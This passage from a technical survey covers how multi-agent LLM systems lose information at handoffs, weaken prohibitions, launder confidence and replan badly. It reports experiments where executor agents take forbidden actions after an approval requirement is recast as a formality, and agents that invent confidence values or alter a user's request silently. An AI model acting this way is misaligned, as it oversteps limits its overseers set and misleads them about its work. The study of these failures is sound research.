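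$$h = -\ln p_M - (-\ln p_H) = \ln\frac{p_H}{p_M}.$$

If $p_H$ is 0.9 and $p_M$ is 0.8, then $h\approx0.118$. Taxes add up, so three such handoffs multiply the chance of success by $e^{-3h}\approx0.70$. In the model, a single agent pays no tax but works with an ever longer context, while a team starts each part of the job with a fresh context and pays the tax at every boundary. (A summary that removes distractions could in principle make $h$ negative. The model rules this out by assumption.)

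### How often handoffs fail

The usual reference here is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Cemri, Pan and colleagues closely analysed 150 traces (full records of agents' runs), identified 14 kinds of failure, and extended the analysis to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the exact number was 1,642 and that a language model labelled the full set.

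The 14 modes fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Misalignment covers agents that withhold information, ignore what another agent told them, fail to ask for clarification, drift off the task, restart a conversation, or act against their own stated reasoning. It accounts for about a third of the failures, compared with 37% in an earlier version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that was based on just over 200 traces.

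Roughly a third of failures come from handoffs, but this is only an estimate. It includes cases where an agent drifts off its task, which can happen after a perfect handoff. It also excludes loss of conversation history, which is in the design group but may well involve a bad handoff.

Later work has mostly kept MAST's categories but limited what they can show. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. Lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps no longer arise as team failures when agents work for different people and keep private records. Other categories change meaning, because an act that is loyal to one agent's user can be a failure for another's. *ToMAS* (2026) adds that agents often fail to combine what each knows even when every message arrives.

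Another complication is that common failures aren't always the harmful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to successful runs as well as failed ones. With the model Gemini-3-Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs, but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification separated the two much better, at 66% against 14%. (The same work gives misalignment a share of 32.3%, including 6.8% for failures to ask for clarification. This may simply repeat MAST's own figure, so it shouldn't count as confirmation.)

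Agents may also lose less evidence in handoffs than they fail to find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 300 traces in which agents had a relevant result but ignored it or didn't share it with an agent that needed it, compared with 715 in which they failed to retrieve the evidence or matched it to the wrong thing, and only 14 in which they misread it. But agents made claims without adequate evidence in 764 traces, and a complete handoff could at least have shown that those claims were guesses.

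### A missing field name

Most of what a handoff loses is hard to count, because a summary can convey the same fact in many ways. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by tracking the exact name of a data field, which a paraphrase can't preserve. The benchmark tests how well language models build agents for businesses. An orchestrator interviews a simulated business user and hands the programming to a coding agent, which sees only the orchestrator's written instructions.

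Some of the agents need to read attached documents, which arrive in a field named "file_data". The orchestrator's instructions include this name. Srivastava and colleagues counted a handoff loss when the orchestrator knew the name of a required field but never passed it on. They found handoff losses in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), all involving the attachment field. Only 126 builds involved attachments, so the rate among those builds was 23%.

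In one of these builds, the orchestrator told the coder only that the document text was in the input. The coder guessed three plausible field names, all wrong, so the finished agent reviewed documents for compliance without receiving their text. The fault was silent because the agent still returned answers. This build scored 0.37, while another build of the same agent, whose coder was told to decode the file data, scored 0.50.

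Compliance builds with a handoff loss averaged 0.18, and those without one averaged 0.44. The lost name can't explain all of this gap, because weaker models lose it more often and would probably have built worse agents anyway. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 attachment builds each. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of 18, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18.

Srivastava and colleagues ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their makers' own coding tools, where one agent both reads the interface file and writes the code. None of the builds failed to read attachments. The researchers now plan to give the coding agent the interface file directly. This fix works for anything the receiver needs word for word, because the orchestrator no longer has to decide what to include.

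It can't recover information the orchestrator never obtained, though. The 25 failures over the format of the *reply* had other causes, and in 19 of them the orchestrator hadn't asked the business user for the required fields. Even Opus 5 got only 65% of the requirements the simulated user could have supplied, while human builders got 83% and typically asked many more questions.

### Asking before the work moves on

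If the receiving agent is missing something, it can ask. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed AgentAsk, a small module that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask one of them a question before the work continues.

The researchers first audited 824 execution logs. Human annotators examined each message and sorted the errors into four types. The table adds payroll examples and figures from the researchers' later tests on public benchmarks.

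| Error type | In the payroll system | Share in the audit | Share on benchmarks | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | The note gives hours per fortnight as hours per week | 36.8% | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Data gap | The note omits the rule on public holidays | 29.1% | 36.8% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | "The limit" means the weekly limit to the researcher and the daily limit to the coder | 27.3% | 20.7% | 58.3% |
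| Capability gap | The orchestrator asks the researcher, which can only search, to calculate back pay | 6.8% | 11.6% | 49.5% |

The audit shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of handoff errors, not what share of all failures begin at a handoff. The mix also depends on the type of work, as the benchmark column shows.

At each handoff, AgentAsk decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to ask. Lin and colleagues first trained it to imitate a stronger model's choices, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and questions that needed no follow-up, and penalised repeated questions. In the payroll example, a good question would be "How old is the source for the 40 hours?" Asking the researcher about public holidays would also help. The researcher can't answer, but the coder would learn that the decision belongs to the payroll manager.

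Lin and colleagues added the module to four existing multi-agent frameworks and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The module raised average accuracy by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points. The headline gain of 4.69 points came from GPT-5, which they tried in the same role as an approximate upper limit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one framework's accuracy rose from 93.26% to 94.86%, while running time increased by 8% and cost by 4.9%. With GPT-5 asking the questions, accuracy reached 95.10%, but the run took 29% longer and cost 34% more.

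These gains are useful relative to the overhead, but some may not come from repaired handoffs. A module that reads every message is also a second model working on the problem, and a question such as "Are you sure about that step?" can prompt an agent to redo its arithmetic. The main comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of repairing handoffs. The last column of the table counts an error as settled when the module judges that no further question is needed, which is weaker evidence than checking that the answer was right.

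### How a prohibition becomes a caveat

The receiving agent is most likely to ask a question when something is visibly missing. But a handoff can mention everything and still change what the receiver does. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* using "blockers", their term for prohibitions that hold until someone meets a condition.

In one task, an agent has to send a vendor summary before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review before anyone shares such material externally, and the approval is missing. A reviewing agent notices this, but the next message describes the approval as a formality that someone can complete afterwards. The agent that carries out the work acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks for the summary to be sent anyway. No one has granted permission or hidden the problem, but this last agent mentions the approval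 without treating it as a requirement.

Each run had three stages. A reviewer with all the records identified the blocker. A separate model call wrote the handoff, and Sun and colleagues varied the instructions and context for this call. An executor then read the handoff and chose from a fixed list of actions, without access to the full policy or the approval records. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 main runs, across six model configurations, so any loss came afterwards.

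Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields: an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. They count a blocker as weakened if the handoff omits it, defers it, presents it as a caveat, or drops the details needed to act on it.

| What happened to the blocker | Weakened | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged | 0% | 0% |
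| A deadline came first | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| The others appeared to agree | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| A similar past case served as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| It became a change to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Earlier stages kept calling the risk low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| The next agent had to sort out the approval | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| It went through several rounds of summary | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| It went through a summary with fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |

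Repeated summaries damaged the most handoffs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. A plausible reason is that a summary that omits the blocker gives the next agent no particular reason to go ahead, whereas a deferred approval leaves the decision to that agent. In one example, the handoff also presented an old memory note as if it were authorisation.

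Sun and colleagues created these pressures deliberately, so the rates measure how easily a blocker fails under them, not how often such pressures occur in real companies. The study also simulated the several rounds of summary within a single model response. Results differed greatly between models. Across all conditions combined, including the unchanged copies, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did so in 58% of runs with its reasoning mode on and 43% with it off.

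Sun and colleagues then tried repairing the damaged handoffs. Without a repair, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81% of runs. Restoring only the unmet condition lowered the rate to 73%, while restoring only the instruction to stop lowered it to zero. Knowing that an approval was missing was therefore not enough to reliably stop the executor. This result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the executor's instructions told it to stop for an explicit blocker but proceed despite caveats.

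They also left 64 damaged handoffs as they were and told the executor to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still defective. For that executor, the check worked about as well as a repair. But another agent might later read the same record without that instruction, and anyone who judged the system by its final actions would have no reason to correct the record.

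### Confidence laundering

The researcher also left its doubts about the 40-hour figure out of its message. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where one agent makes a shaky choice and passes on only the choice, and the receiver relies on it more than the evidence warrants.

They treat the sender's state as a probability distribution $\pi$ over its possible outputs. The interface is a function $\Phi$ that reduces this distribution to one output, $y^*=\Phi(\pi)$, for instance by picking the most probable. Very different distributions can then give the same output. Suppose, adapting their numbers to the payroll system, that the researcher considers thresholds of 40, 38 and 35 hours. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The coder receives "40"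 in both cases because it is the most probable threshold in each.

Shi and colleagues measure the loss with entropy,

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log_2\pi(y),$$

which is zero for complete certainty and about 1.58 bits for an even split between three options. The first distribution has an entropy of 0.33 bits and the second 1.58, so the second researcher is close to picking at random. After the handoff, the entropy of the message is zero in both cases.

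The two cases call for different actions. Suppose a reliable check of the threshold takes the coder one hour, and a wrong threshold takes ten hours to fix later. If the probabilities are accurate, the expected repair time from skipping the check is 0.5 hours in the first case and 6.4 hours in the second. The coder should therefore check only in the second case, but it can't tell which case it is in. It could estimate for itself how reliable "40" is, but Shi and colleagues stress that this isn't the same as receiving the researcher's estimate.

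*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a chain of forecasting agents. The later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance.

The simplest way to pass on an agent's doubts is to send a confidence score or a sentence describing them along with the answer. Shi and colleagues think that these lose too much, since a single number can't show whether the problem is an ambiguous question or a weak source. They propose also passing on part of the model's internal state, which they call latent uncertainty. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question 20 times using web search, and classed a question as uncertain if the answers varied in meaning. A simple classifier recognised the uncertain questions better with the internal state than with a score, a written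 description or the answer alone.

That is evidence that the internal state contains information about uncertainty that the answer lacks, but not that a team of agents makes better decisions with it. The method also requires compatible models and access to the inner workings of both. A more serious problem is that variation between answers measures how consistent a model is, not whether it's right. If the researcher finds the same outdated page every time, it will answer "40" in all 20 attempts, and even a perfect transfer of its uncertainty would make the wrong answer look reliable to the coder.

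### What typed fields catch

Engineers usually address bad handoffs by replacing free text with a contract. The contract includes a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each must hold, and software rejects any message that doesn't conform. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that free text leaves almost no limit on what can go wrong, and quotes GitHub's engineers, who blamed unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability".

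In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running engineering simulations, one phase produces a problem specification and the next produces a simulation plan. Both follow a fixed format, and a human engineer approves each. The agents pass on nothing else from their working conversations. The agent that runs the simulation receives only the plan, so it can't check it against the specification and catch a requirement that the plan left out and the engineer overlooked.

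Contracts are good at exposing missing items. In *AppSci-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a compliance agent that reported violations but omitted a required true-or-false verdict. The benchmark rejected all 50 of the agent's outputs in each of three trials, which made the fault visible enough for any developer to find and fix. Structure also helped in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Summaries that kept a fixed set of fields weakened 27.8% of blockers, compared with 97.2% for the other repeated summaries, and led to no forbidden actions.

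The 27.8% nevertheless shows that a fixed format doesn't preserve everything. The field that most often went missing was the one for who could resolve the problem, which was absent or too vague in 22% of these summaries. (This figure is less certain than the others. When five language models judged a sample of handoffs without knowing the conditions, their majority agreed with the study's automatic scoring of this field only 65% of the time.)

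A harder problem is a field that holds a valid but wrong value. Suppose the payroll company adopts a contract, and the researcher fills it in like this:

| Field | Required type | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly threshold | Number between 0 and 168 | 40 |
| Source | Text | Labour office web page |
| Confidence | Number between 0 and 1 | 0.95 |
| Open questions | List, may be empty | (empty) |

The software accepts all four values, but the threshold is wrong, the source is six years out of date, and the researcher made up the confidence number. The empty list could mean that no questions remain or that the researcher didn't think about them. Shi and colleagues observe that a structured field looks as if someone has validated it, so the coder now has more reason to trust the figure than it had with the plain message.

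Default values make this worse because they hide the fact that an item is missing. In *AppSci-Bench*, one of the banking agents transferred a customer to a human colleague with a free-text summary but omitted the form's field for the reason. The system filled in "other", although the correct reason was an unconfirmed external communication, and the transfer went through without an error.

Better contracts can reduce these problems. A field can have no default and accept "unknown" as an answer, so that an agent doesn't have to invent a value. A rule can also link fields, so that if the source is more than a year old, the software marks the threshold as provisional and holds the handoff until someone confirms it. That rule would have caught the six-year-old page, but it wouldn't catch a typing error in a page from last week or a researcher's misreading of a current one. To catch those errors,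 someone has to check the value against the law itself, which means repeating part of the researcher's job.

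## When does replanning contain a fault, and when does it make things worse?

Suppose the coder in the payroll system does ask about the 40-hour threshold, and the researcher reports that its source is six years old. The orchestrator now has to deal with a fault halfway through the job. It could send the researcher to search again, correct the one figure, draw up a new plan or hand the problem to the payroll manager. Replanning means replacing the remaining steps of a plan during execution. It can stop a fault before other agents build on it, but it also changes instructions that agents are already following, which can start another cascade.

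### A replanning loop, step by step

Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft Research, has a well-documented replanning loop (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-One*, 2024). An orchestrator directs four specialists: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. The orchestrator keeps known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses and the plan in a task ledger, and tracks the current attempt in a progress ledger.

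At every step, the orchestrator fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should receive. If the team is looping or making no progress, the orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. In the experiments, it ended the attempt when the count exceeded two, which gave the agents some room to recover from small errors themselves.

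**Diagnose.** The orchestrator then considers what went wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently.

**Choose a response.** It updates the facts and guesses in the task ledger and revises the plan.

After each plan update, all the agents clear their contexts, so none of them can keep following the old plan. But they also lose anything that isn't recorded in the ledger, so a reset can lose the same kinds of information as a handoff.

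If the researcher's web search keeps timing out, this loop works well, because the counter rises and the orchestrator looks for another source. But with the outdated page, the search succeeds, the coder writes the function and the tests pass, so the orchestrator records progress at every step and the counter stays at zero. If something else later triggers a new plan, the 40-hour figure may stay in the ledger as a known fact even after the reset.

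Fourney and colleagues removed the full ledgers, leaving an orchestrator that only chose which agent would act next. Performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools. The orchestrator had lost planning, progress tracking, loop detection and explicit instructions, so the drop doesn't show how much replanning alone helps.

A loop like this also needs a limit, or a team with an impossible task will keep replanning. In a sample workflow from July, Microsoft (2026) allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. Developers can also require a person to approve or revise the plan, according to Microsoft's documentation. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a related system, the orchestrator needs the user's approval for any new plan.

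### Retry, repair, replan or abandon

An agent that detects a fault has four basic responses, which differ in how much of the plan they change.

| Response | What changes | In the payroll system |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Nothing: the same step runs again | The researcher repeats a search that timed out |
| Plan repair | Only the broken part of the plan | The researcher uses another legal database, and the later steps stay as they were |
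| Full replanning | All the remaining steps | The company uses a vendor's overtime calculator, and the coder connects it to the payroll software |
| Abandonment | The goal itself, at least for these agents | The orchestrator stops and passes the job to the payroll manager |

Models differ a lot in how they respond when a tool fails. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that studied blockers) tested twelve models on 300 cases where a tool had returned an error and a suitable substitute was available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78% of cases and retried the broken tool in under 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched in only 44% and retried in 24%. GPT-4o switched in 42%, but in 46% it used another tool for a different action, which changes the plan without fixing the fault.

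Even without a fault, reconsidering a decision can make it worse. In the same benchmark, six open-weight models reviewed and revised their own choice of next step under two kinds of instruction. Correctness fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, by up to 17 percentage points. The benchmark paper attributes this to over-correction, because these short-term decisions already took feedback from earlier steps into account. Revising a complete plan before execution usually helped, and so did revising single steps with guidance from a critic. An orchestrator that rethinks its next step after every message, without new evidence, may therefore introduce errors.

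### A threshold for starting again

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) uses a mathematical model to determine how much damage justifies a new plan. The model compares repair, replanning and abandonment, but leaves out simple retries.

Say that a plan has $n$ actions left, and that a disruption makes some of them impossible. Every action that depends on a broken one, directly or through other actions, now needs another look. The depth of the damage, $d$, is the share of the remaining actions that are either broken or dependent on a broken one. The values of repairing, replanning and abandoning are

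$$U_R(d) = V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma n\,\delta_R(d),$$

$$U_P = V - c_P - \sigma n\,\delta_P, \qquad U_A = W.$$

$V$ is the value of completing the best plan still available. A repaired plan may be worth $\Delta(d)$ less, because it has to fit around what is left of the old one. $c_R(d)$ and $c_P$ are the effort of working out the repair and the new plan. The terms with $\delta$ are the number of actions each response adds or removes, divided by the number of actions in the plan. The stability price, $\sigma$, is the harm each such change does to everyone who relied on the old plan. $W$ is the value of giving up, for example by passing the job to a person.

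Deeper damage takes more work to repair but doesn't change the value of a new plan. So if replanning is better than giving up, there is normally a threshold $d^*$ below which the agent should repair and above which it should replan. If giving up is better than replanning, the agent should repair shallow damage and abandon the task when the damage is deep.

For example, several of Tewari's figures use these values, in arbitrary units. The plan has 30 actions left. Completing the best available plan is worth 40, and giving up is worth 20. Working out a new plan subtracts 3, and each action added or removed subtracts 0.25 for lost stability. A repair at depth $d$ subtracts $6d^{1.2}$ for working it out and $8d^{1.5}$ for lost quality, and it adds or removes $0.25d\times30=7.5d$ actions. A new plan adds or removes $0.8\times30=24$ actions, which subtracts 6, so replanning is worth $40-3-6=31$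 at any depth.

| Depth of damage | Lost quality | Cost of working out the repair | Cost of changes | Value of repair | Value of replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 38.0 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 33.6 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 30.1 | 31 |

The two options are equally good at a depth of about 0.65. If a person could take over and achieve a value of 35, replanning would never be the best choice. The agent should then repair up to a depth of about 0.41 and hand the job to the person beyond that.

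The threshold depends heavily on the stability price. With $\sigma=0$, it drops from 0.65 to 0.32. If making a new plan also takes no effort, it drops to zero, and an agent that ignores everyone else should replan after every disturbance. But if planning takes no effort and $\sigma$ is still 0.25, repair remains better up to a depth of about 0.48. In this model, when planning takes no effort, the only reason to keep a plan that isn't the best available is that others depend on it. This matters for agent systems because a language model can write a new plan in seconds but may not consider the agents and people the change disrupts.

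The plan's structure affects the choice too. If $R$ is the number of pairs in which one action depends on another, directly or indirectly, a single broken action chosen at random affects $1+R/n$ actions on average, including itself. For 30 actions in one chain, that is 15.5, and for three separate chains of ten it is 5.5. With the threshold at 0.65, a fault in any of the first 11 steps of the long chain calls for a new plan, while a later fault calls for repair. In the three short chains, one fault can affect at most a third of the plan, so repair is always better. (These counts assume the worst case. If the researcher finds the same figure in another database, the later steps can stay as they are.)

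Finding out how deep the damage goes also takes effort, and it isn't always worthwhile. Suppose, in the example above, that the depth is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. An agent that can't tell which should repair, for an expected value of about 32.1. If it could find out first, it would repair at 0.2 and replan at 0.9, for an average of about 34.5. A diagnosis is therefore worth up to 2.4, nearly as much as working out a whole new plan. If both possible depths were above 0.65, a diagnosis would be worth nothing, because the agent would replan either way.

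In an extended version of the model, faults keep arriving and every repair adds "patch debt", an ongoing penalty for working with a heavily patched plan. It can then make sense to tolerate small mismatches, repair larger ones and rebuild the plan after several repairs. The debt is an assumption, though, and Tewari notes that a repair that tidies the plan could reduce it.

The theory is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter. Tewari ran no experiments with agents, and the numerical checks, which include about 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model, confirm only that the results follow from the assumptions. Someone has to choose the stability price, and the model applies it equally to every change, although changing one step that three agents rely on will usually do more harm than changing five that no other agent sees. The model also covers only a single agent that already knows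 something has gone wrong, so it excludes silent faults, which are the main problem in the payroll example.

### What repair preserves

The question is much older than language models. Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved that reusing an old plan is no more efficient in the worst case than planning from scratch, and that changing as little of the old plan as possible can be harder than starting over. So the argument for repairing a plan can't depend on saving computation.

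Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) made a different case, based on plan stability, their term for how close the new plan stays to the old one. They argued that people and other agents rely on plans being predictable. Tewari reports that in one set of their experiments, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%.

In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in travel planning. They took accepted itineraries, made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable, and asked several systems to fix the trip. The full replanner used the model Gemini 3.8 Flash to extract the requirements and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary. The repair system used no language model and changed only as much of the old itinerary's structure as it had to. Of 500 cases with a single disruption, the replanner handled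 485 correctly and the repair system 484. But the replanner made 6.6 changes per successful revision and kept 65% of the original arrangements, while the repair system made 1.0 and kept 93%.

The replanner and the repair system had similar success rates, but the replanner also rearranged bookings that were still good. It did this partly because nothing in its design rewarded similarity to the old itinerary, and a replanner with that goal might be much more stable. When several bookings failed at once, the same replanner had the highest success rate of all the systems, which fits the idea that starting over works better when a plan is badly damaged. However, Tewari reports that with every other model in the study, the replanner did no better than the repair system on these cases.

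In 125 of the single-disruption cases, the required hotel was unavailable and no valid itinerary existed, so the correct response was to give up. The repair system recognised all 125. The replanner also recognised all of them when it used Gemini, but only 68% when it used DeepSeek V4 Flash. An agent that doesn't recognise an impossible task will either waste effort on it or change what the user asked for without saying so.

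### When the fault is silent

In all the travel cases, the system could identify which booking had failed. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that also tests silent faults. It has 270 simulated tools, such as currency converters and flight booking, and 400 tasks that each require a series of them. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, for 2,000 cases in total. A fault is either visible, such as a "not found" error, or silent, such as a negative number of items in stock, and either transient, so that a retry fixes it, or permanent.

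An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route, or stops when there is no other route. The table gives average recovery rates for nine models that were told in their instructions that tools might fail.

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Averaged over both columns, the recovery rate was about 60% for visible faults and 23% for silent ones. The top row shows that a permanent fault is hard to handle even when the agent can see it, because the agent has to find a different route or accept that there is none. Silent transient faults are perhaps the most frustrating, since repeating the call would have fixed them.

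The warning helped some models far more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks with a silent transient fault under the standard instructions, but 43.25% with the warning. MiniMax-M2.7 completed just over 9% either way. The warning also outlined ways to recover, so the gain may not come from greater suspicion alone. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs that contained a fault, so the results don't show how often a warned agent would reject a correct answer or repeat a step for no reason.

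Larger models aren't an easy solution. Across the study's six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in completing tasks without faults, 3.66 times the 4.88-point gain in recovery. The exact ratio is uncertain because the sample is small and the models, which come from several developers, differ in much besides size. Still, the gap suggests that good results on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how well an agent will handle faults.

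Agents recovered best when a task had a straightforward substitute for the broken tool, and worse when it had none. They also did worse, and made more unnecessary calls, as the number of possible combinations grew.

ToolMaze tests single agents, and Zhu and colleagues leave cascading failures to future work. Some of the results should still apply when the failing "tool" is another agent. An orchestrator can easily detect that a researcher has crashed, but not that it has returned a wrong figure in the right format. The wrong figure may be even harder to detect than those in ToolMaze, because a negative stock count looks odd by itself, while a researcher can supply a plausible explanation along with its 40 hours.

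Retrying also works differently with agents. A simulated tool with a permanent fault gives the same bad result every time, but an agent may give a different answer on the second attempt, and the orchestrator then has to decide which one to accept. Replacing an agent is riskier than replacing a tool, since the old agent may have unfinished work or promises to others that its replacement doesn't know about. But an agent can answer questions about its sources, which most tools can't.

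### A worse match that worked better

A new plan doesn't have to resemble the one a person would write. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours and setting it as the home store. The agent wrote a plan made up of subgoals, then tried to carry them out. If a subgoal kept failing, the agent decided whether to continue from the last successful one or discard the plan, and it could replan only once.

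The researchers compared the agents' plans against subgoals based on experts' annotations. When agents wrote their plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that corresponded to at least one human step fell from 70.6% to 65.0% after replanning, and perfect matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. When agents used PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Yet the agents completed more of their subgoals after replanning and succeeded at more tasks overall.

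Replanning probably helped because the agents had seen the websites by then, whereas their first plans relied on guesses about where a menu or a filter would be. Easier subgoals in the new plans could explain part of the rise in completed subgoals, but probably not all of it, because overall success also rose. A language model judged both measures, with manual checks on a sample. The benefit depended on the model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little.

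Departing from the expected plan did no harm when a single agent was working on a website. In a team, the same change could cause problems because other agents may have planned their work around the original steps. A person who approved the original plan might also have relied on a safeguard that the new plan lacks.

### How one agent's new plan breaks another's

Suppose the orchestrator in the payroll system gives up on the coder and decides to use the vendor's overtime calculator. Even if this is a good plan, it can cause trouble in at least three ways.

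The old plan created commitments. The reviewer has booked the test copy of the payroll software for tonight, and the coder has told the payroll manager which data the new function will need. Nobody cancels either arrangement, so the manager spends the afternoon preparing a file that no agent will use.

Another problem is stale state, which is information that was correct when an agent read it but no longer is. The coder may have started a long task before the change and not check the shared context again until it finishes. It then overwrites the connection to the vendor's calculator with its own function, even though each agent has followed the plan it knew about.

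Finally, agents may duplicate work. If the orchestrator assumes that a slow researcher has failed and gives the search to a second one, both may finish. A duplicate search only wastes money, but if two agents both issue back pay, people will be paid twice.

Magentic-One avoids some of this by clearing every agent's context when the plan changes. That works inside the team, but it can't undo an email or a booking. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, keeps a shared ledger that gives every task an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. A second researcher could see that the search already has an owner. But someone still has to update the entry when the first researcher stops, and the ledger doesn't stop an agent from acting on a version it read an hour ago.

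The philosophical basis for telling others about a change goes back to Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991), which argues that a team differs from individuals who happen to want the same thing because its members have a joint persistent goal. Roughly, this means that they all believe the goal has not yet been reached, all want to reach it, and all know this about each other. They must keep the goal until they mutually believe that they have reached it, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer applies.

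If the researcher learns before the other agents that the company's staff are exempt from overtime law, it no longer has a reason to work on the overtime function. An agent working alone could stop there, but a team member takes on the new goal of making sure the whole team knows. Otherwise, the coder would keep writing a function that nobody needs and relying on a partner that had already stopped working on it.

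An agent that drops a shared goal should report which goal it dropped and why, and the orchestrator should treat the change as unresolved until the affected agents acknowledge it. This only approximates the mutual belief that Cohen and Levesque require, in which everyone believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. No finite exchange of messages over an unreliable channel can guarantee that. Their definition also concerns the goal more than the steps towards it. The orchestrator that switched to the vendor's calculator still had the same goal, so a rule that covered only abandoned goals wouldn't have required it to tell anyone. Agent systems need a similar rule for any change to a step that another agent relies on.

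### How four attempts become 64

Retrying seems much safer than replanning because it leaves the plan alone. But retries multiply when several layers of a system each make their own. Suppose the orchestrator asks the researcher up to four times for the overtime threshold. Each time, the researcher calls its search tool up to four times, and each time the tool contacts the legal database up to four times. If the database is down, one request can produce

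$$4\times4\times4 = 64$$

calls to it. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, uses the same arithmetic to warn against retries at several layers.

The multiplication is easy to miss in testing because it hardly matters while faults are rare. If each call to the database fails independently with probability $f$, the expected number of calls per request is

$$\frac{1-f^{64}}{1-f}.$$

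This is about 1.1 if 10% of calls fail, 2 if half fail, 10 if 90% fail and 47 if 99% fail. So the retries add very little load while the database is healthy and a lot when most calls are failing. If overload is causing the failures, the retries can keep the database from recovering.

If the orchestrator can replan twice and each new plan gets a fresh allowance of retries, the maximum rises to 192 calls. Agents can also retry in a way that no setting controls, by rewording a failed request and sending it as if it were new.

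The simplest remedy is to retry at only one layer, usually the one directly above the fault, and have it report a final failure to the others. That brings the maximum back to four. Another remedy is a retry budget. Google's engineers describe a limit of three attempts per request and a rule that a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its traffic. When every request is failing, three attempts each would triple the load, but the 10% rule limits the increase to about a tenth. An agent system can set one retry budget for the whole job, which all agents share and which doesn't reset when they replan.

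With backoff, a client waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, and adds a random delay so that many clients don't all retry at the same moment. This spreads the calls out and gives the database time to recover, but it doesn't reduce the maximum number of calls. For actions with lasting effects, such as payments, each request also needs a unique identifier so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore repeats. None of these measures helps with the outdated web page, because the researcher can retrieve it without an error.

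### A stale plan at Amazon

A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 involved both a stale plan and an overloaded recovery. The automation was conventional software, not built on language models. AWS described the incident in its post-event summary (2025).

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. AWS used two kinds of program to keep DynamoDB's DNS entries current. A "planner" regularly produced new plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three "enactors" applied the plans, working independently so that one failure wouldn't stop the updates.

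Late on 19 October, in AWS's Northern Virginia region, one enactor became unusually slow and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the planner kept producing newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them. The slow enactor then applied its much older plan to the main DynamoDB address, overwriting the newer one. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but the result was out of date by the time it applied the plan.

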